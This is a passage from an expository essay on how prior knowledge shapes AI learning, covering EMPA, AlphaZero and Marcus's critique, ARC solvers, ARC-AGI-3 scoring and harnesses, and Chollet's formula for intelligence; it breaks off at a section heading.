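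In ablations, the researchers removed parts of EMPA to see how much its performance depended on them. When they replaced its exploration with random moves or removed parts of its planning, EMPA failed to win a single level in many games, at a rate comparable to Double DQN's. A vocabulary of objects and rules was therefore not enough without good methods of exploring and planning. But the ablations don't settle the question, because those methods use the vocabulary too. EMPA explores by making objects touch, since its designers assumed that contact reveals the rules.

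None of the ablations removed the vocabulary itself. A more direct test would have people and EMPA play games with rules outside VGDL, such as objects that affect each other from a distance. If people still learned quickly and EMPA didn't, the language EMPA shared with the original games would explain much of its success there.

The overall match also hides differences in how people and machines succeed. Like EMPA, which it resembles, the model in *Language and Experience* did about as well as people overall. But in a game where players had to protect others from a pursuer, the model's median was four levels and people's was zero, probably because the model could plan the next few moves quickly and accurately. The model also always experimented systematically, while some people did so more than others, which partly explains why they did better.

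Later programs use more expressive languages than VGDL. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) points out that VGDL can express only rules about collisions between pairs of objects, and that EMPA's inference was slow. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) introduced TheoryCoder, which writes its theories in Python and can play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words around. But a language model writes the Python, so knowledge from text replaces some of the designers' knowledge.

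In Botos and colleagues' comparison, language models matched people's learning about as closely as EMPA did. EMPA's particular vocabulary therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning at a human-like speed, at least for a system that has already learned a great deal from other sources.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with

DeepMind described two of its game-playing programs from 2017, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, as learning "tabula rasa". AlphaGo Zero played only Go, while AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi. The original AlphaGo had trained on human games and used hand-built features of Go positions, but these two programs did neither. Their networks started with random weights and trained on games that each program played against itself.

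In both programs, a network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves are most worth exploring. A tree search then explores those moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, spending most of its simulations on promising lines. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training. The network was then trained to predict which moves the search favored and the result of the game. Even a poor network can improve this way, because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone.

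AlphaZero's designers built the rules into its search as a perfect simulator, which can calculate the position after any imagined move and determine whether the game is over and who won. Someone who has just learned chess also knows the rules, but can't follow hundreds of imaginary games without making mistakes.

The designers also matched the network's input and output to the board. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Most of them show where each type of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it, and others contain information such as whether castling is still allowed. The output is a stack of 73 grids, with one number for each of 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves.

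In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) also tried a plain list of moves instead of grids for the network's output. Training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same, so the output format mattered little.

AlphaGo Zero also had the advantage of built-in knowledge of Go's symmetries. A Go position, like an ARC grid, has eight rotated and reflected versions, and the same rules apply to all of them. AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight and also rotated or reflected positions at random during its search. AlphaZero's designers left this out because chess and shogi lack these symmetries; pawns, for instance, move only forward. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Strong play therefore didn't depend on the built-in symmetries,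 although the two programs' training also differed in other ways.

### Marcus's objection to "tabula rasa"

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were far from blank slates. He describes an agent's abilities as the product of its innate algorithms, representations and knowledge, together with its experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero had a tree search, convolutional layers suited to patterns on a board, the rules of Go and a method of using its symmetries. Even leaving the symmetries out for chess required a person to know that rotating a chessboard changes the game.

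Marcus points out that DeepMind's Atari network was closer to a blank slate than the Go programs, since it had no rules, tree search or game-specific augmentation. He concludes that the Go programs owed part of their success to their extra built-in structure. He also suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari network on Go and didn't report that it failed, but he offers no evidence of this.

Some of what the designers supplied was also more specific than anything people are born with. A person who knows Go can try it on a board of a different size or lose on purpose, but Marcus expects that AlphaGo Zero would need new training to do either. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well, but still describes AlphaZero as achieving a general form of "tabula rasa" learning, limited to three games.

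Silver and colleagues at DeepMind claimed that AlphaZero had no domain knowledge beyond the rules, and their paper lists how they used those rules and the shape of the board. The list omits tree search, which they regard as a general-purpose method. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a method counts as knowledge. Tree search contains no facts about chess, but it is well suited to problems in which a program can simulate the consequences of its choices, so it is at least an inductive bias.

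The best reply to Marcus was MuZero, another DeepMind program. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that it matched AlphaZero in all three board games without a built-in simulator of their rules. MuZero learned to predict the information used in its search, such as which moves were promising and who was likely to win. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes it as the latest step in a series: AlphaGo Zero did without human games and hand-built features, AlphaZero extended the method to other games, and MuZero did without the rules in its search. Performance held up or improved at each step.

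MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had predicted that a DeepMind system for both board games and video games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of the company's earlier systems had. MuZero handled both while using less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero.

MuZero addresses the part of Marcus's objection about rules, but not the part about tree search, which it still used. Its practice games also followed the real rules, because software for each game produced the next position and determined the winner. MuZero learned each game's structure from this feedback instead of starting with it, as AlphaZero did.

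AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, about 240 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. Silver and colleagues tested the trained program against other programs rather than people. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program that evaluated positions using features designed by people. These results are strong evidence that a program can reach superhuman strength without copying human games or strategy, but they are not evidence that it learns efficiently from as little practice as a person gets.

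### Hand-written operations for ARC

The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, relied on manually encoded knowledge and did very little learning. The competition drew 913 teams, and the winning program, by a competitor known as Icecuber, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it used brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and this remained the main approach to ARC for the next three years.

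A program of this kind might have one operation that rotates a grid, another that picks out the largest object and a third that changes its colour. For each puzzle, it tries combinations of these operations until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output. It then applies that combination to the test grid. The program infers a rule from a few examples, but it can find only rules that its designers' operations can express, and it retains nothing from one puzzle to the next.

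Some of the operations contain the same kind of knowledge that Chollet expected people to bring to the puzzles. *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* (2024) describes a library that began with 74 operations on whole grids and later grew to 98, including new ones for finding objects and selecting them by size or symmetry. The library needed six methods of finding objects because what counts as an object changes from puzzle to puzzle. Touching squares of different colours might form one object in one puzzle and several in another. People can switch between these interpretations without being given a list of them.

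A larger library can express more rules but makes each one harder to find. If each of 98 operations turns one grid into another, there are 98<sup>2</sup> = 9,604 programs of two steps, about 941,000 of three steps and 92 million of four. *MADIL* (2025) explains that this growth is why searches often stop at three or four steps. These searches also tend to use the output grids only to check finished programs, so they get little guidance while building them. A person who notices that every output is symmetrical can dismiss most of the possibilities.

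Icecuber scored 20.6%, and most other searches of this type scored below 10%. Such a search can fail because its library lacks an operation that the puzzle needs, or because it stops before finding the right combination of operations. Michael Hodel, who won a later ARC contest, wrote a library that helps separate these causes, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) uses it. The library has 160 operations and comes with a correct program for each of the 400 original training puzzles. If a program using these operations fails to solve one of those puzzles, the cause is therefore its search and not a missing operation.

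The winning score in 2020 was well below the human average that Hu and colleagues list, although the people may have faced easier or harder puzzles. Even a matching score would have been little evidence of learning. The operations worked on hidden puzzles, so they were more general than a list of memorised answers, but the programmers, rather than the program, had worked out which concepts were likely to be useful.

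In 2024 the best competition score on the original ARC's hidden puzzles rose to 53.5%, mainly through test-time training. In this method, a network trains further on each new puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, traces the method to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman's work in 2023. Programmers no longer have to write every operation for such networks, but the networks' earlier training and the altered examples they train on also supply knowledge.

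Language models can now write the operations as well. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes two hand-designed libraries that proved too limited for the range of ARC puzzles. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identify the main concepts in 1,000 training puzzles, giving priority to those that appeared in at least three, and used Anthropic's Claude Code to help turn them into a library of 91 functions. The library's concepts therefore came partly from the analysis of a model that had learned from vast amounts of text, although the library may look like the earlier ones.

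## Language models: knowledge from text, instructions and tools

A large language model is pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. From this text, it may learn facts, strategies and conventions that took people a long time to work out. The text may also include discussions of the task on which the model is later compared with people. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

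Starting knowledge is harder to measure in a language model than in a program like EMPA. EMPA's designers could list every kind of rule they had given it, but nobody can do this for a language model, because its knowledge is spread over billions of weights and nobody chose it piece by piece. Ablation is also harder. Carpenter and colleagues could remove one rule from BETTERAVEN and count the problems it then failed, but researchers have no simple way to remove what a language model has learned about puzzles from text and leave the rest of its knowledge intact.

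A model can also get knowledge after training from its harness, the program that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and passes on its actions. An instruction such as "fetch the key before you try the door" lets a model skip exploration that a human player has to do.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers gain little in the long run by building their own knowledge into AI systems. Such knowledge helped at first in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, but systems that relied on search or learning did better as computing power became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should give systems methods for discovering knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

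Language models seem to fit this account. Their designs contain few assumptions about language, and they improved as companies trained larger ones on more text. But Rogers objected in 2026 that the human knowledge has only moved into the data. Someone who writes a rule for forming plurals supplies knowledge of English, and so do the millions of people whose correct plurals end up in a training set.

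The objection hardly affects Sutton's advice to engineers, since learning from text worked better than writing rules. It matters more for claims about where a machine's ability comes from. AlphaZero produced its own training games, whereas a language model's data already contain the results of human learning. Sutton made a similar point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he described language models as a way of using massive computing power that also puts in a lot of human knowledge.

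Researchers can measure how much that knowledge helps by giving the same game to a pretrained model and a network with random weights. *Odysseus* (2026) made this comparison with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. If the two learners also differ in size and design, pretraining can't explain the whole difference between them. The random-weights copy in Botos and colleagues' brain-scan test avoided this problem, but such a copy can't play a game.

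### Traces of ARC in a model's training

Pretraining can also teach a model about a particular test. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example in which ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor gave the colour for each number. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code.

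The colour code hardly helps in solving a puzzle, and Gemini could have learned it from web pages about ARC. ARC Prize suspects a more serious problem, that leading models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most hidden test puzzles would resemble at least one that the model had practised on. The colour code shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not that anyone trained Gemini in this way.

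According to *ARC Prize 2025*, a model's ability to reason still depends on how well its training covered the subject. *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this with human reasoning, which it describes as not bound by domain knowledge. That contrast is too sharp, because players in Dubey and colleagues' study took about ten times as long to finish a game when the researchers masked all its object cues, even though they could reason as well as ever.

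### Games without instructions

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3, its set of games without instructions, to reduce how much specific knowledge helps a player. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

The designers allowed only core knowledge, as in the original ARC. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

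These rules don't give people and models the same starting knowledge. Most of the human players had presumably played video games before, and a language model has read about more games than anyone could play. The model also receives each grid as text, as it did with the older puzzles.

ARC Prize tested 486 people on 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all.

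The way the games were selected favours people. A game that baffled the human testers went back to its designer, even if it suited a machine's knowledge, and ARC Prize's standard was that random moves should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. This selection makes sense if the aim is to find things that people can do and machines can't, but the games are therefore not a neutral sample of unfamiliar problems.

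The final benchmark has 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and uses another 55 for its competition.

### Scoring by actions

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level that the model completes,

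level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the model used)<sup>2</sup>

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores (10/100)<sup>2</sup>, or 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise wasteful play, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% instead of 50%.

Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes the first three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower levels but can't raise a game's score above 100%.

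The example of 100 actions could not occur on ARC Prize's leaderboard because, to save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, which here would be 50. The lowest score above zero on a level is therefore (1/5)<sup>2</sup> = 4%.

ARC Prize first used the second-best player as the baseline and later switched to the median player. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. A model that needs 20 actions scores (10/20)<sup>2</sup> = 25% against the second-best player and (14/20)<sup>2</sup> = 49% against the median. The choice of baseline can nearly double a score, but it makes no difference on levels that the model never finishes.

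Even the median is a demanding standard, because it covers only people who completed the level. If four of the ten testers completed it, the baseline is the third-fastest tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. A model with that score would match the average tester, even though it would seem to have about half of human ability.

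### Scores below 1%

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.1%. ARC Prize gave the models no tools, and its instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

A much simpler system had scored higher in a 2025 preview competition, with 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a convolutional network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The language models were tested on different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but knowledge from text seems to have given the language models little help at first.

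Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed low for months. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The next record was 1.5%, announced in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. By then the testers had noticed that OpenAI's and Google's models responded to the instructions differently from other models, and had reworded them to invite every model to carry information forward. Even in a test without tools, results depend on how the instructions are worded.

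### Harnesses made for the games

Before the release, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model write Python code to search and transform the record of its past moves. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

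ARC Prize concludes from this that the text format of the grids can't be what holds models back, since Opus 4.6 succeeded with it. But Opus 4.6 had Python in TR87 and not in the standard test, so reading the grids may still have been an obstacle in the standard test. ARC Prize also concludes that success with a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The two games are weak evidence for this, because the researchers had built the harness for three other games. Both games were therefore unfamiliar, and the harness worked on one and failed on the other.

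The official leaderboard excludes task-specific harnesses because ARC Prize wants to measure a model's intelligence, not "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for one benchmark. To show how much human design can raise a score, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves.

ARC Prize wants to test models under conditions similar to those of human players, who haven't seen the games before and have no strategy advice or tools. It aims to test what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met before. Results from specially built harnesses go on a separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores.

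In the summer of 2026, harnesses brought scores on the public games close to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema, in which the model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. Unlike EMPA, which was limited to its designers' vocabulary of rules, the language model can use any rule it can express in code.

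Schema scored 98.98% with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games. However, whenever Schema scored below 80% on a game, it got a second attempt with a different model or a higher reasoning setting, and the better score counted, while people had only one attempt. Anyone building a harness could also study the public games first, so these scores are weak evidence of how Schema would do on new ones.

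High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may not require a harness made for its games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for a minimal harness that software developers already use in their products.

ARC Prize's competition is a better test of whether a method carries over, because entries have to play hidden games. Entrants could prepare their systems for this type of game, but could not tailor them to the specific games used for scoring. ARC Prize gave its first mid-year award to the company Tufa Labs for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python, much like the Duke system. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the full competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

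### Reasoning that the harness discarded

OpenAI argued in July 2026 that the standard harness had made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The model reasons privately before each action, but the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model could then see only its earlier moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn.

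The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 grids. A person playing under these conditions would forget every plan after each move and, later in the game, the opening moves too.

OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its own products. The company had an interest in a higher score, but it compared the same model on the same games, so the gain is good evidence that the settings matter.

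Chollet largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he said that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. Models from different companies may then run under different conditions, which Chollet considered tolerable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's new score beat the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. The two scores came from different sets of games. OpenAI had used the easier public games, while the Opus 5 figure, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was a verified score on the leaderboard, which uses only semi-private games.

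Opus 5's score was nearly four times the previous record, and Anthropic did not explain the improvement. The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. If either contributed, the model may have learned things useful for these games during training, which a rule against special harnesses does not prevent.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter preserved its private reasoning between turns and used compaction, as OpenAI had recommended. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

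| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The amount of private reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, but with the Standard harness, Astra did better with none than with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while most private reasoning is lost after each move.

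OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness. The harness accounted for the last 37 points, but not for the whole score. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with the same two kinds of help, and on easier games. With standard harnesses, the best OpenAI score on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so the model itself had improved a great deal.

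At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure, but does not claim that Astra is a human-level general intelligence.

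The measure counts only actions, so a model can reason, run code and rehearse a plan many times without affecting its score. People can also think before they move, but their test sessions lasted 90 minutes and they were asked to stop after about 20 minutes on a game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra was still more efficient in actions, but people would win a comparison based on money.

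Other companies' models soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with a provider adapter, and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a new benchmark with tasks that require inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

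Some smaller models solve the older static puzzles but fail at the games. ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Training on many similar static puzzles could explain such a gap, but so could weaker memory or planning over a long game.

### Memory, tools and advice

A harness can give a model knowledge about a particular game, or it can restore a general ability. Replaying a person's moves is an extreme case of supplying knowledge, and strategy advice from someone who has studied the games does so to a lesser degree. Keeping the model's reasoning from one turn to the next restores a general ability without adding any information about the game.

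Human players remember what they were trying to do a moment ago. If a model can't, its score partly measures the effect of forgetting, so the Provider Adapter is the fairer of Astra's two tests for comparing models with people. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness mainly to compare models from different companies through the same simple interface. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with only its own notes.

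Tools are harder to classify. Giving a model a general-purpose tool like Python does not reveal a game's rules, but the human players had no computer or even a scratch pad. In one maze game, ARC Prize let Astra run code through a harness called PRO-LONG. Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

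A model can be given a more complete memory than a human player, who can't remember every square of every past screen. Alexis Fox, one of the developers of the Duke harness, and co-authors won the top paper prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition for a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code.

The table compares the same model with and without each kind of help.

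| Model and games | Help added | Score without (%) | Score with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, TR87 variant | Code that searches past moves (Duke) | 0 | 97.1 |
| Opus 4.6, BP35 | Code that searches past moves (Duke) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Kept reasoning and compaction | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | Writing and testing the rules as a program (Schema) | 13.3 | 95.35 |
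| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Kept reasoning and compaction | 62.7 | 99.9 |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol roughly show how much each kind of help contributed. Better memory added 25 points, and Schema scored another 57 points above that. Some of those 57 points may come from Schema's second attempts. The rest probably come from its method of writing and testing rules. That method is general enough for many problems, but people who knew what kind of games the model would face chose it, whereas human players had to come up with their own.

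The line between a model and its harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning. It began as an outside technique for getting better answers from GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from current harnesses to be built into models too. Companies may already run tools that testers can't see behind the interface ARC Prize uses to test their models. Developers could also train a model on thousands of similar games, and the official test would then count what it learned from them as the model's own ability.

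## A formula for prior knowledge

A score that counts only actions leaves out what the player knew beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet proposed including that knowledge in the measurement. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, and wrote a formula that divides a system's success by the amount of information about the task that its design and training provided. He needed a common unit for things as different as the rules of chess, the layout of a network and a training example, so he chose bits of program length.

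### Knowledge measured in bits

The algorithmic complexity of an object, which Chollet writes as H, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A text of 10,000 letters that repeats "ab" has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. If the 10,000 letters are picked at random, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that lists them all.

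H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it can use y. If x is a random text and y is the same text backwards, H(x) is large but H(x | y) is tiny. The difference, H(x) − H(x | y), is the amount of information y contains about x.

Chollet applies this to the solution of a task, Sol, which is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill. The initial system is the learner before it trains on the task. Its priors are

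P = (H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system)) / H(Sol)

P is the share of the solution that the learner already contains. When only the number of switches controlled the lamp, a solution needed 11 bits, one for the lamp's state at each count, and an instruction to count the switches. The designer's line of code supplied the instruction, so the program had to learn only the 11 bits.

Experience, E, covers what the training data could tell the learner. Chollet adds up the following difference over all the steps of training and divides the total by H(Sol):

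H(Sol | system at this step) − H(Sol | system at this step, new data)

Data irrelevant to the solution do not increase E, and neither do facts the learner has already absorbed. But useful information that the learner receives but fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears, so a slow learner ends up with a larger E.

The last quantity is developer-aware generalization difficulty, or GD. It is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and the best training solution, meaning the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training data:

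GD = H(Sol | best training solution, initial system) / H(Sol)

GD is near 0 if the test resembles the training, and near 1 if success in training hardly helps on the test. It is "developer-aware" because it also accounts for the initial system, including whatever its developers built in.

For each task, Chollet multiplies the level of skill by

GD / (P + E)

and then averages over the tasks. The full formula also weights each task by its importance, which someone has to decide, and each possible course of training by its probability.

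### Two systems with equal skill

In an example with invented numbers, the shortest solution to a task takes 1,000 bits. System A's designers knew the task well, while system B's did not. Each system learns its training data the first time it sees it, and the best training solution contains exactly the bits that training supplied.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits unknown before training | 100 | 800 |
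| Bits supplied by training | 50 | 400 |
| Bits still unknown | 50 | 400 |
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| GD | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.053 | 0.667 |

Both systems reach the same skill, but B's result is nearly 13 times as high as A's. Someone who compared only the training data would prefer A, which needed an eighth as much information as B. If A had seen its 50 bits ten times before absorbing them, its E would be 0.5 and its result would fall to 0.036.

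In this example, GD is what remains after subtracting P and E, so the result depends only on their sum. A system with P = 0.05 and E = 0.9 would do as badly as A. This fits Chollet's view that designers can give a system skill through either their own knowledge or training data.

### Knowledge priors and learning priors

Chollet set aside reflexes and similar bodily equipment as too specific to matter, and divided a learner's other inborn traits into two kinds. Knowledge priors are about things in the world, such as the expectation that objects persist. Learning priors govern how experience turns into knowledge, such as the assumption that complicated things consist of simpler parts. He argued that a test should control for knowledge priors, because a learner with more of them has an unfair advantage, but not for learning priors, which are part of the intelligence the test is supposed to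 measure.

He conceded that where to draw this line is subjective. A convolutional network's shared filters could count as knowledge about pictures or as a good way of learning from them. Marcus and DeepMind disagreed about tree search for much the same reason.

The formula does not separate prior knowledge from the learning method either, because P compares the solution with the whole initial system, including that method. If the method favours the right kind of solution, H(Sol | initial system) is smaller and P is larger. The formula can therefore penalise a system for some of what Chollet considers its intelligence.

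### Comparing only systems with similar priors

Nobody can calculate P for a person, so Chollet advised researchers to compare only systems with similar prior knowledge, and to give them similar amounts of practice on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers knew in advance. The system that ends up with more skill is then the more intelligent one. A test for both people and machines should assume only the knowledge people are born with, state all of those assumptions, and require no more practice than a person could manage.

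ARC follows this advice rather than the formula. Chollet himself listed ARC's weaknesses, including that he had not measured how difficult the generalization was and that scientists may not understand core knowledge well enough to list it. Spelke's list differs from Chollet's, and the details have also changed within the ARC series. *ARC-AGI-3* has a separate heading for basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, which neither list has, and it has no heading for number.

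Even a complete list would not make the comparison equal. Designers who follow the rule build in only what is on the list, while adult players also have the experience that helped them in Dubey and colleagues' unmasked game.

*ARC Prize 2025* predicted that ARC-AGI-3's scoring would allow the first formal comparison of learning efficiency between people and AI, and it treated learning efficiency and action efficiency as the same thing. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this an "opinionated decision" to let one number stand for data, time, computing and risk. In Chollet's formula, the number of actions roughly substitutes for experience (E). The score does not include prior knowledge (P) or generalization difficulty (GD), which the designers try to control by making the games unfamiliar.

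That makes the result depend heavily on which games the designers choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. The definition allows any set of tasks, so this objection applies more to ARC than to the formula.

### The choice of programming language

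The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Chollet's formula needs a fixed reference language. He relied on a standard theorem that switching languages changes H by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, objects that this bound does not help when the formula uses ratios. If the two complexities in GD are 1 and 100 bits, GD is 0.01. In a language where every program is a million bits longer, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and GD is almost 1.

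The same change raises the results for systems A and B to about 1,053 and 1,667. B still leads, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of nearly 13.

A more damaging choice would be a language whose ready-made commands include the 900 bits that A's designers supplied. The solution would then take only 100 bits, and A's P would be zero. Suppose that B's initial 200 bits were among those 900, and that its training, like A's, supplied 50 of the remaining 100 bits. The two systems would then tie, with P = 0, E = 0.5 and GD = 0.5.

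Such a language is clearly unfair, but there is no agreed way to identify a fair one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any object, some language gives it a complexity of 1. It suggests using a "natural" language without extreme biases, but someone must still judge which biases are extreme. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which turns a related definition of intelligence into a working test, reports that the choice of language can significantly affect the results. It uses a very simple language for the test's first version.

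Choosing a description language means choosing priors. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, so each one favours what is simple by its own measure. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) argues that without an interpreter for the descriptions, all behaviours are equally complex. A measure of prior knowledge based on program length therefore has to start by assuming some prior knowledge, through the choice of language.

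Even with an agreed language, no program can calculate H for every object. A researcher who finds a short program knows that H is at most that program's length, but usually can't rule out a shorter one. Gurevich adds that no computable estimate can stay within a fixed margin of H for all objects. Because P is the difference between two such quantities, an estimate of P could be too high or too low. Gurevich still finds the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency valuable, and concludes that it doesn't really depend on this mathematics.

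### Programs with unlimited time

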